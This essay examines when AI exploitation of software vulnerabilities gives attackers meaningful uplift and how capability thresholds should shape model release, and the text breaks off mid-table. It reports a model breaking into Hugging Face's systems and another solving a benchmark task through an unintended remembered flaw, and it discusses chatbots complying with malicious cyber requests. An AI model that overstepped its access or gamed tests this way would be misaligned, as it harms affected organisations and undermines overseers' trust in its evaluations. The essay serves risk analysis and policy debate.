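# When AI exploitation of software vulnerabilities gives attackers meaningful help, and what test results should mean for releasing a model

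## What exploitation involves and what "uplift" compares

Exploiting software means using a flaw in a program to make it do something its owners would not allow, such as running a stranger's commands or disclosing private files. The flaw is called a vulnerability, and the code or sequence of actions that uses it is called an exploit. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take scarce human skill. AI models can now do both, and they can also help repair the flaws they find, so their developers have to decide who may use them and on what terms. That decision became urgent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit every major operating system and browser, and gave it only to selected partners. Much of the argument since then has been about "uplift", meaning how much more attackers can do because a model is available.

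### From a flaw to an intrusion

In an invented example, many companies run the same file-transfer server, which is open to the internet so that customers can upload documents. The program copies the name of each uploaded file into a fixed-size block of memory, but its developers forgot to check that the name fits. Nobody notices for ten years, until someone finds the flaw by reading the code closely or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program random input until it crashes.

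The finder usually then produces a proof of concept, here a file with an overlong name that crashes the server. It proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, which is often all the maintainers need to write a fix. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept does not establish that anyone could use the bug to cause harm. To take control of the server, an attacker has to turn the stray write into a predictable ability, such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory, and then combine several such abilities until the server runs the attacker's commands. Modern systems make this harder by shuffling the layout of memory, so that an attacker cannot guess where anything is, and by confining risky code to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the system. Getting past these defenses often takes more than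 one flaw. Google's review of attacks in 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026) by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, describes several exploits that chained three or more vulnerabilities for a single goal.

Many flaws never get this far. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which they thought would be hard to exploit. The model also found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way. It did write exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

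Reliability also matters, because an exploit that works one time in five may crash the server the other four times and alert its owners. Attackers sometimes get only one try, which is why, as Cheng and colleagues note, stability is often critical in the exploits that people buy and sell.

Suppose the exploit for the file-transfer server works every time. The attacker still has to find companies that run the server, and each break-in gives access to one machine, which may hold little worth stealing. The attacker then has to install a way to return, collect passwords, move through the network to the customer database, copy or encrypt the data, and demand money, all without being detected. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) uses a standard model of an attack in which exploitation is the fourth of seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization,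 delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An attacker who can trick an employee or buy a stolen password may not need a software exploit to get in.

Exploits are nonetheless the single most common way attackers gain access. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, found that 32% of intrusions in 2025 began with an exploit. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks staff into granting access, came next at 11%. A separate study of more than 22,000 breaches by the telecoms company Verizon found almost the same share for exploits, 31%, up from 20% a year earlier (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*). A model that only writes better exploits is therefore directly relevant to about a third of intrusions.

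### Zero-days, n-days and the wait for a fix

While the file-transfer server's maintainers don't know about the missing check, it is a zero-day and has no fix. Definitions vary slightly. NIST, the US standards agency, requires in its glossary entry for *zero day attack* that the vulnerability be previously unknown. Charrier and colleagues include any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a public patch, even if the vendor already knew about it. They counted 90 of these in 2025.

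Once the maintainers publish a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day, and the danger can rise for companies that are slow to install the patch, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see where the maintainers added the check. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". CyberScoop reports that, in Verizon's data, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

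Attackers are quicker. Google's estimate of the mean time to exploit a vulnerability, counted from the release of the patch, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 figure means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available. The average can only cover exploited vulnerabilities, and a few zero-days exploited long before their patches would pull it down, so it doesn't describe the typical vulnerability. But it does suggest that defenders have little time. A model that finds new flaws can add to the number of zero-days, and a model that turns a fresh patch into an exploit within hours makes a 43-day wait more dangerous.

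### One finding, two uses

The report of the missing check is equally informative to someone who wants to fix the flaw and someone who wants to exploit it. People in the field call this dual use, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, considers it inherent in using language models for security work. Mythos Preview can write exploits although Anthropic did not train it specifically to do so. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at patching.

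Even the exploit can help defenders, by showing which flaws are dangerous. In the FreeBSD operating system, the model found a flaw that might have looked harmless from the source code, since a standard protection normally blocks attacks of that type. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection was missing at that spot. This information helps a maintainer with a hundred bug reports and time for only ten decide which to handle first. The maintainer then has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every customer's machine, while an attacker needs only one customer who has not installed it.

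### What uplift compares

"Uplift" is a slippery word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it presumes an improvement that the evidence may not show, and partly because research communities use it for different questions. Some mean any gain in human performance from AI, while safety researchers are chiefly interested in gains that add to risk. For a decision about release, the useful version is a difference in harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, take the risk with an AI assistant deployed, safeguards included, and subtract the risk that would exist without it:

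uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Expected harm has parts of its own. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four of them:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They assume that an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. This ignores partial successes, as they acknowledge, but it captures an important limit. A model that makes one step certain to succeed cannot raise the attack's chance of success above the product of the remaining steps' probabilities.

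Measured uplift depends on three choices. One is whose ability to measure. A novice may go from no chance of success to some chance, an expert who could have written the exploit anyway may mainly save time, and a model that runs the attack by itself removes the need for a skilled person. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members differ in whom they consider. Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled actor", Microsoft's "High" level to a low-to-medium skilled one, and OpenAI's "Critical" level to a model that develops exploits without human intervention. Several thresholds also require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that these words have no settled meaning.

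Evaluators must also choose what to measure. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They propose measuring time, success rate, the skill required and how easily the model repeats a task across many targets. Murray and colleagues add the ability to reach larger and better defended victims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

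Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which is the help attackers are assumed to have without the model. Murray and colleagues start from a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Amazon's threshold counts help only if it goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools". A stricter comparison sets the new model against every model that attackers can already use, and the difference is its marginal uplift. Controlled trials also require a choice of baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that describes an uplift study as comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. Researchers must still decide whether the second group gets a search engine, last year's model or nothing.

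A small example with invented figures shows how much these choices matter. An attack on a company with the file-transfer server takes three steps: breaking in, reaching the database, and getting the data out. Each complete attack does $100,000 of damage. Without AI, 100 novices and 10 expert teams each make 10 attempts a year. The novices succeed at the three steps 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, so they complete one attack in every thousand attempts. The experts succeed 90%, 80% and 90% of the time. A new model then becomes available that helps only with breaking in.

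| Who attacks | Baseline | What the model changes | Yearly harm without it | Yearly harm with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | No AI | Break-ins succeed 40% of the time, up from 1% | $0.10 million | $4.00 million | $3.90 million |
| Novices | An open-weight model that already gives 38% | Break-ins succeed 40% of the time, up from 38% | $3.80 million | $4.00 million | $0.20 million |
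| Experts | No AI | Break-ins succeed 95% of the time, up from 90% | $6.48 million | $6.84 million | $0.36 million |
| Experts | No AI | The same, and each team makes 30 attempts a year instead of 10 | $6.48 million | $20.52 million | $14.04 million |

The model is the same in every row. Compared with no AI, it multiplies the harm from novices by forty, but compared with a free model that is nearly as good, it adds only about 5%. The largest effect in the table comes from the time experts save. A test that measured only their success rate would miss this and find almost no effect. Ratios can also mislead, since the experts' roughly threefold increase adds far more damage than the novices' fortyfold one. Even if the model broke in every time, novices would still fail in nine out of ten attempts because they would still be bad at the other two steps.

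### The release options

How much of this uplift reaches attackers depends on who gets the model and in what form. From the most closed to the most open, a developer can choose among these:

1. Internal use only. The developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders benefit only from what the developer passes on, such as bug reports.
2. Vetted partners. Selected companies and maintainers get access, usually to repair important software before similar models spread.
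3. General release with safeguards. Anyone can use the model through the developer's service, while trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks and monitoring stand between users and its most dangerous abilities. Some developers add trusted access, which loosens these limits for vetted security professionals.
4. General release without cyber safeguards. The developer still runs the service, and can add restrictions later or shut it down.
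5. Open weights. Anyone can download the model's parameters, run them privately and train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall them.

People disagree about when a model's ability to exploit software gives attackers meaningful help. Some think it does once the model has been shown to produce working exploits for well-defended software. Others think a test score is weak evidence of risk without findings from defended networks and real attacks. Still others count only what the model adds to the tools that attackers already have.

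People disagree about what test results should mean for releasing a model. Some think a result above a threshold set in advance should oblige the developer to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. Others would give the model to defenders first and everyone else later. Those who think attackers gain little, or that defenders gain more, favour a general release with safeguards, and in some cases open weights. Some researchers would have developers use the scores to estimate expected harm and base the release decision on that estimate.

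## The view that demonstrated capability is enough

Some people think a developer knows enough to act once its model has found an unknown flaw in an up-to-date browser and written a working exploit for it. On this view, the developer should strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back without waiting to establish whether criminals would use it or how much damage they would do, because evidence of harm would come too late to be useful.

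### Why act before anyone is harmed

On this view, a model that passes a test has the ability being tested, at least under the test's conditions, while a model that fails may only have needed more time or better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for classifying dangerous abilities, therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do.

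OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, a model released in September 2026, spent 29 hours breaking into a browser. The supervising experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. If the experts had stopped at 29 hours, they would have had no evidence that Astra could break into the version people use.

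Evidence of harm mostly arrives slowly and after release, since investigators may never learn which tools an attacker used. Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI notes in the framework that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them. It commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

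Some releases can't be undone, most obviously the release of open weights. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers cyber misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then shut off the model. Shutting it off would stop further misuse of the model, but it wouldn't take back the exploits the model has already written or the data attackers have already stolen. If the model can attack many systems at once, there may also be little time between small-scale and large-scale misuse.

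This view rests on a judgment about which mistake is worse, releasing a dangerous model or needlessly delaying a harmless one. If releasing a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm, delay is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. The ratio is invented, and the harm from delay includes whatever defenders lose by going without the model. But anyone who thinks the ratio is high will want to act long before the evidence is conclusive.

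### What the thresholds measure

Developers have built this reasoning into their safety policies through thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several ways to set one. The computing power used in training is the easiest basis to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A threshold based on the likelihood and severity of harm addresses the risk directly, but developers find both hard to estimate. Most of the Forum's members have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. Their main shared worries are that models will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that models will carry out whole attacks by themselves.

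The wording of a threshold determines what a developer has to prove. For five thresholds, the table lists the ability and the harm separately. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, and the others come from the Forum's list, which gives the wording in force in January 2026.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What harm the threshold mentions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | More attacks of existing kinds, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is a reason for the threshold, not a condition. |
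| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal | Possible catastrophe, for example if a single actor hacks military or industrial systems. This is a reason, not a condition. |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to produce the harm in the next column | "Additional expected harm at severe scale". This is a condition. |
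| Anthropic, cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-days | None beyond the word "destructive" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | None |

OpenAI can therefore class a model as Critical without showing that anyone is likely to be harmed. It made its judgment about harm earlier, when it chose the threshold. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during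 development too, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified them.

However, OpenAI links the same ability to very different amounts of harm, so readers cannot tell from a Critical rating how much harm the company expects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word for its top cyber tier. But that policy covers harm starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

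Google includes harm in the threshold itself. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels". These describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. Google has to estimate expected harm because testers can't observe it the way they can observe a working exploit. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes Google's estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists. Far more data exists on cyberattacks, but none of it covers attackers using a model that hasn't been released yet.

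Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, but Google judged that it did not provide the uplift that the critical level requires, according to Google's description quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google thus begins to act when a model demonstrates an ability, but keeps its strictest requirements for models that it expects to add severe harm.

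Anthropic's definition is almost entirely about ability, but the company has changed what it commits to do after a dangerous test result. In February 2026, a month after the date of the Forum's list, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the revision rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this could produce "a world that is less safe". That argument is about competitors and doesn't bear on whether the tests are useful. Two months later Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release, so the weaker commitment did not make its decision more permissive in that case.

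### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI was acting on what its models might be able to do well before Astra. On one hacking exercise, its models' best score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning and testing as though every new model could reach High. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes having treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even with no direct evidence.

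OpenAI applied the same rule one level higher on 7 August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests and expert assessments of Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI did not yet say that Astra had reached that level, but it tightened security around the model, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of those jobs were still on hold eleven days later. The company had separately stopped some training for two weeks after a different model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

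On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. According to its summary, which follows the half of the definition that covers zero-days, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but took control using a different one it remembered from the following year, so the task did not measure what its designers intended.

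OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. According to OpenAI's launch figures, which appear in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in running its own code 39.0% of the time on this test, against 11.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ThaiCERT, a Thai cybersecurity team, adds that Astra used about half as much text to reach its result. The fall from 100% to 39% is hard to interpret because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and the newer test may not. Still, Astra could not have learned these exploits in training, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

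Another internal test had 22 targets resembling software that OpenAI uses. Nearly all of them had flaws unknown to their maintainers. Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

The most direct evidence came from what OpenAI calls expert-led assessments. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research, because the definition of Critical excludes human help. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It chained several new browser flaws into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found several new flaws in the core of a hardened operating system, and went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

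OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The August announcement reversed the burden of proof. Under the wording of the 2025 framework, the full requirements apply only after somebody shows that a model has reached a threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to accept a delay until somebody shows that the model is below it. OpenAI's reason is that a poor result on some tests can help rule a level out, but a good result doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't rule out anything. OpenAI has already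 retired two of the tests it used for the High level because they had become too easy for its models. Unless testers keep producing harder ones, more and more models will be impossible to clear.

If every result is only a lower bound, failing a test can't completely rule out a hidden ability, and OpenAI's rule, read literally, would never clear any model. In practice "rule out" must mean something like "consider unlikely enough", but OpenAI gives no figure for how unlikely. Google's alert threshold is one way around the problem. Its testers look for an observable ability below the critical one and treat its appearance as a warning.

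### How much the thresholds can settle

OpenAI's wording is easy to criticize. OpenAI hasn't defined how many systems count as "many", and its detailed account of fully autonomous work covers one browser and one operating system. "All severity levels" could mean that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious flaws, or that it must handle the whole range. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything.

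The term "hardened" is the hardest to apply. OpenAI counted its browser and operating system as hardened, while Irregular reported no success against fully hardened targets in its tests of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the firm had switched off the sandbox around web content for one browser exploit, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Even OpenAI's experts discovered only after Astra's first success that their browser lacked some of its normal protections. The Forum admits that its members have reached little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

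A precise threshold might be worse, though. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a perfect score on ExploitBench, anyone could have checked the result, but the score would have depended partly on memorized flaws. The Forum recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence because a single test is unlikely to be enough, although it can't yet say which combination would be. Vague wording also matters less under a "cannot rule out" rule, because doubtful cases are treated as dangerous. Most readings of "hardened" would cover a browser's current official release, so an exploit that escapes its sandbox is not a doubtful case.

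All of this depends on who judges the models, and at present developers judge their own. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products Astra broke into. That is sensible while the products may remain unpatched, but it means most readers have to take the company's word.

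## The view that capability scores say little about real risk

Even if outsiders checked all of OpenAI's results and found them correct, some researchers and security professionals would still object that the risk depends on what attackers will do with a model, which a test of its abilities doesn't measure. In their view, most attackers have little use for a clever new exploit while the old ones still work.

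### Capability, adoption and impact

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) starts from standard risk assessment, in which an analyst identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Benchmark designers identify a hazard when they choose what to test. The score helps with the estimate of frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works, but it can't show whether they will adopt the model or how much harm they could do with it. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities to get expected harm, and a benchmark mainly helps estimate one of them, the chance of success.

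Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, takes little expertise to use, or helps them get past defences. The impact then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people to attack who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails very cheaply, so anyone judging by capability would have expected a surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks these attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishing,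 though they admit that phishers may be slow to adopt the models. The counts also don't show how many people each email fooled, so phishing may have become more effective without becoming more common.

The researchers' own case study looked at attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant and ask it one technical question at a time. They wrote 100 questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each question had a neutral version, which didn't make the purpose obvious, and a second version that made the malicious purpose plain. They put both versions to three leading models of the time, and checked the answers to the neutral version by looking for expected phrases or by running the scripts the models wrote.

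| Model | Complied with the neutral question | Complied when the purpose was plain | Answered the neutral question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, even though the models rarely refused and two of them were right about half the time. They argue that an assistant like this speeds up known techniques but doesn't let attackers reach many more victims, and that people still need technical knowledge to use it. However, they measured only capability and inferred the rest, with no data on how much attackers gained from such assistants. Their questions also didn't cover breaking into systems or moving between machines. They would worry more about an open-weight model that had no safety training and answered far more accurately, or about freely available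 tools that automated a ransomware gang's work after a break-in.

One objection is that nobody can predict which abilities attackers will take up, so evaluators should test widely and treat high scores as early warnings. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but answer that researchers can't prepare for everything and need some way to choose.

### Why a cheaper exploit may change little

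The phishing example is one case of the bottleneck argument, that making exploits easier to produce won't lead to many more attacks if something else is holding attackers back. The best support for this argument comes from research on which vulnerabilities attackers use. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2018) reviews evidence that attackers exploit only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities, and that a handful account for the vast majority of attacks. Exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals buy or rent, drove millions of attacks with only three or four exploits each. Zero-day attacks were just as concentrated. One worldwide study found fewer than twenty zero-days, two of which accounted for about two million attacks.

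Allodi and Etalle also give a simple model of an attack on an industrial plant. The attacker first breaks into the office network at a cost of C₁, which yields a share α of the total value V that the attacker places on the damage. Going on to the control systems costs another C₂, takes time t and succeeds with probability p. The attacker discounts later gains at a rate δ, because a long attack ties up resources and may miss its moment. The second phase is worth attempting only if

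p(1 − α)V·e^(−δt) > C₂

The cost of the first exploit, C₁, doesn't appear in this condition. With their values of V = 1,000, p = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and C₂ = 200, and an assumed α of 0.2, the attacker will skip the second phase if it takes longer than about 1.5 units of time, whether the first exploit costs 100 or nothing. But an AI model that halved C₂ would extend that limit to about 2.3 units, so the argument applies less to models that can also help after the break-in. It also applies less to states, which can wait longer.

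The adoption argument is that criminals keep using an exploit until it stops working. Allodi and Massacci (2015) tested this in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, using records of attacks against more than a million computers. For each version of a program, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it. The arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software changed rather than how long attackers had known about a flaw. Sellers of an exploit kit, for instance, have little reason to update it until too few of its targets are still vulnerable.

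Whether this evidence supports the sceptics depends on why attackers behave this way. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes the delay to the large up-front effort of developing an exploit. If that effort is also why attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, a model that makes exploits easy to write removes the reason. Such a model would change little, though, if attackers ignore most vulnerabilities because three or four exploits already earn enough. The older data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because writing exploits took scarce human skill throughout the period.

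Newer evidence comes from criminals who do have AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected almost 98,000 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 closely. Novices got more out of pre-made scripts than out of chatbots, while skilled members mostly used AI for ordinary programming. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. They then added a sample running to 10 July 2026, by which time AI coding had become common on the forums, especially with Claude. It still worked well only for people who already had the skills, and there was no sign of major disruption to hacking.

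Anyone can join these forums, so the sample leaves out closed groups and state hackers, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the gains were real, forum members would be selling tools and services based on them. That is a good argument about models the members could get, but neither Mythos Preview nor Astra was open to the public by July 2026, so the forums aren't evidence of what criminals would do with models that capable.

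### The dispute over one-day exploits

Sceptics and AI researchers first argued about this publicly in February 2024, when the security researcher Chris Rohlf published *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), a post criticising a paper on AI agents that attacked websites. Two months later, the group behind that paper published a stronger result. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) tested agents on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, the paper's term for n-days that the target hasn't patched.

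Fang and colleagues wrote a 91-line agent that gave a language model a web browser, a terminal, web search and the published description of each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) when given five attempts at each, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The nine other models tested exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 (7%), although it correctly identified five. The researchers estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 in model fees, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

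Rohlf answered within days in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He had found simple public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, linked from the official US database. The agent could search the web and may have found and reused them, so the fact that 11 of the flaws were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data was weak evidence that it had worked out the exploits itself. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 a vulnerability's description but no web access, it failed, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied. He couldn't check further because the group had withheld its prompts, code and outputs. Rohlf thought GPT-4 looked useful for automation, and he warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

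Rohlf's explanation fits the fall from 87% to 7%, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it faces can't look up the exploit. But the rate would also have fallen if GPT-4 had been writing its own exploits from the descriptions, so the fall doesn't show which it was doing. Attackers can search the web too, and wouldn't care whether a $9 exploit was original. On a security mailing list, Arun Koshy (2024) replied to Rohlf's article that what matters is how fast exploits appear compared with patches, and that the people patching were losing.

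In its next paper, the group conceded that single agents did poorly on flaws they didn't know about in advance. Teams of agents could exploit some zero-days, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces.

### What later models have overtaken

Rohlf's central objection no longer holds for the best models. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had recent patches to work from but no internet access, so they couldn't look up an exploit. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It also wrote 8 exploits for a set of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, at about $2,000 each. The Windows flaws all became public after the models' training data ended, and the models had no source code for them.

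In 2024 Rohlf also saw little evidence that models could handle complex or novel flaws. Two years later Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit.

The difficulty of exploiting a flaw also protects software less than it used to. Microsoft had judged exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and crashed the system. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do.

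Other objections still stand. The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript component in isolation, and the Windows ones only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They also believe that scarce expertise held attackers back most at the exploit-writing step. If they are right, the bottleneck argument is wrong for n-days, but their tests measured the model's abilities and didn't examine which skills criminals lacked. Rohlf's complaint about secrecy is still partly valid, because outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview without access from the company, even though it describes them in detail.

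### What sceptics concede in 2026

Sceptics writing after Mythos Preview mostly accept the model's ability but dispute how much it matters. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, Elze (2026) calls the model "legitimately impressive" and says that anyone pretending otherwise is "coping". Elze concedes that it makes n-days, slow patching and systems exposed to the internet more dangerous, and that it may help intruders who already have a foothold gain more control. But Elze argues that most organisations still have a more boring problem, which is that criminals get in with stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and known vulnerabilities.

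Elze concedes more here than the tone suggests. Elze's own list of the ways criminals get in includes known vulnerabilities, and a model that turns patches into exploits makes them easier to use.

Elze also expects technology to adapt, as it did when browsers dropped Java and Flash and exploit kits lost their easiest targets. But the adjustment can be slow and costly. In another of Elze's examples, thieves stole card data from one large retailer after another for years before chip cards and better encryption made the thefts less profitable.

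SANS, a security training organisation, considers Mythos less impressive alone than with software that lets it run code, check the result and try again. It accepts that with such software the model can chain exploits and find new flaws. The need for this software may not hold attackers back much, since Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in 91 lines of code.

### What the view predicts

If the sceptics are right, attacks should change far less than test scores do, even after criminals get hold of highly capable models.

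| What to watch | If the sceptics are right | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
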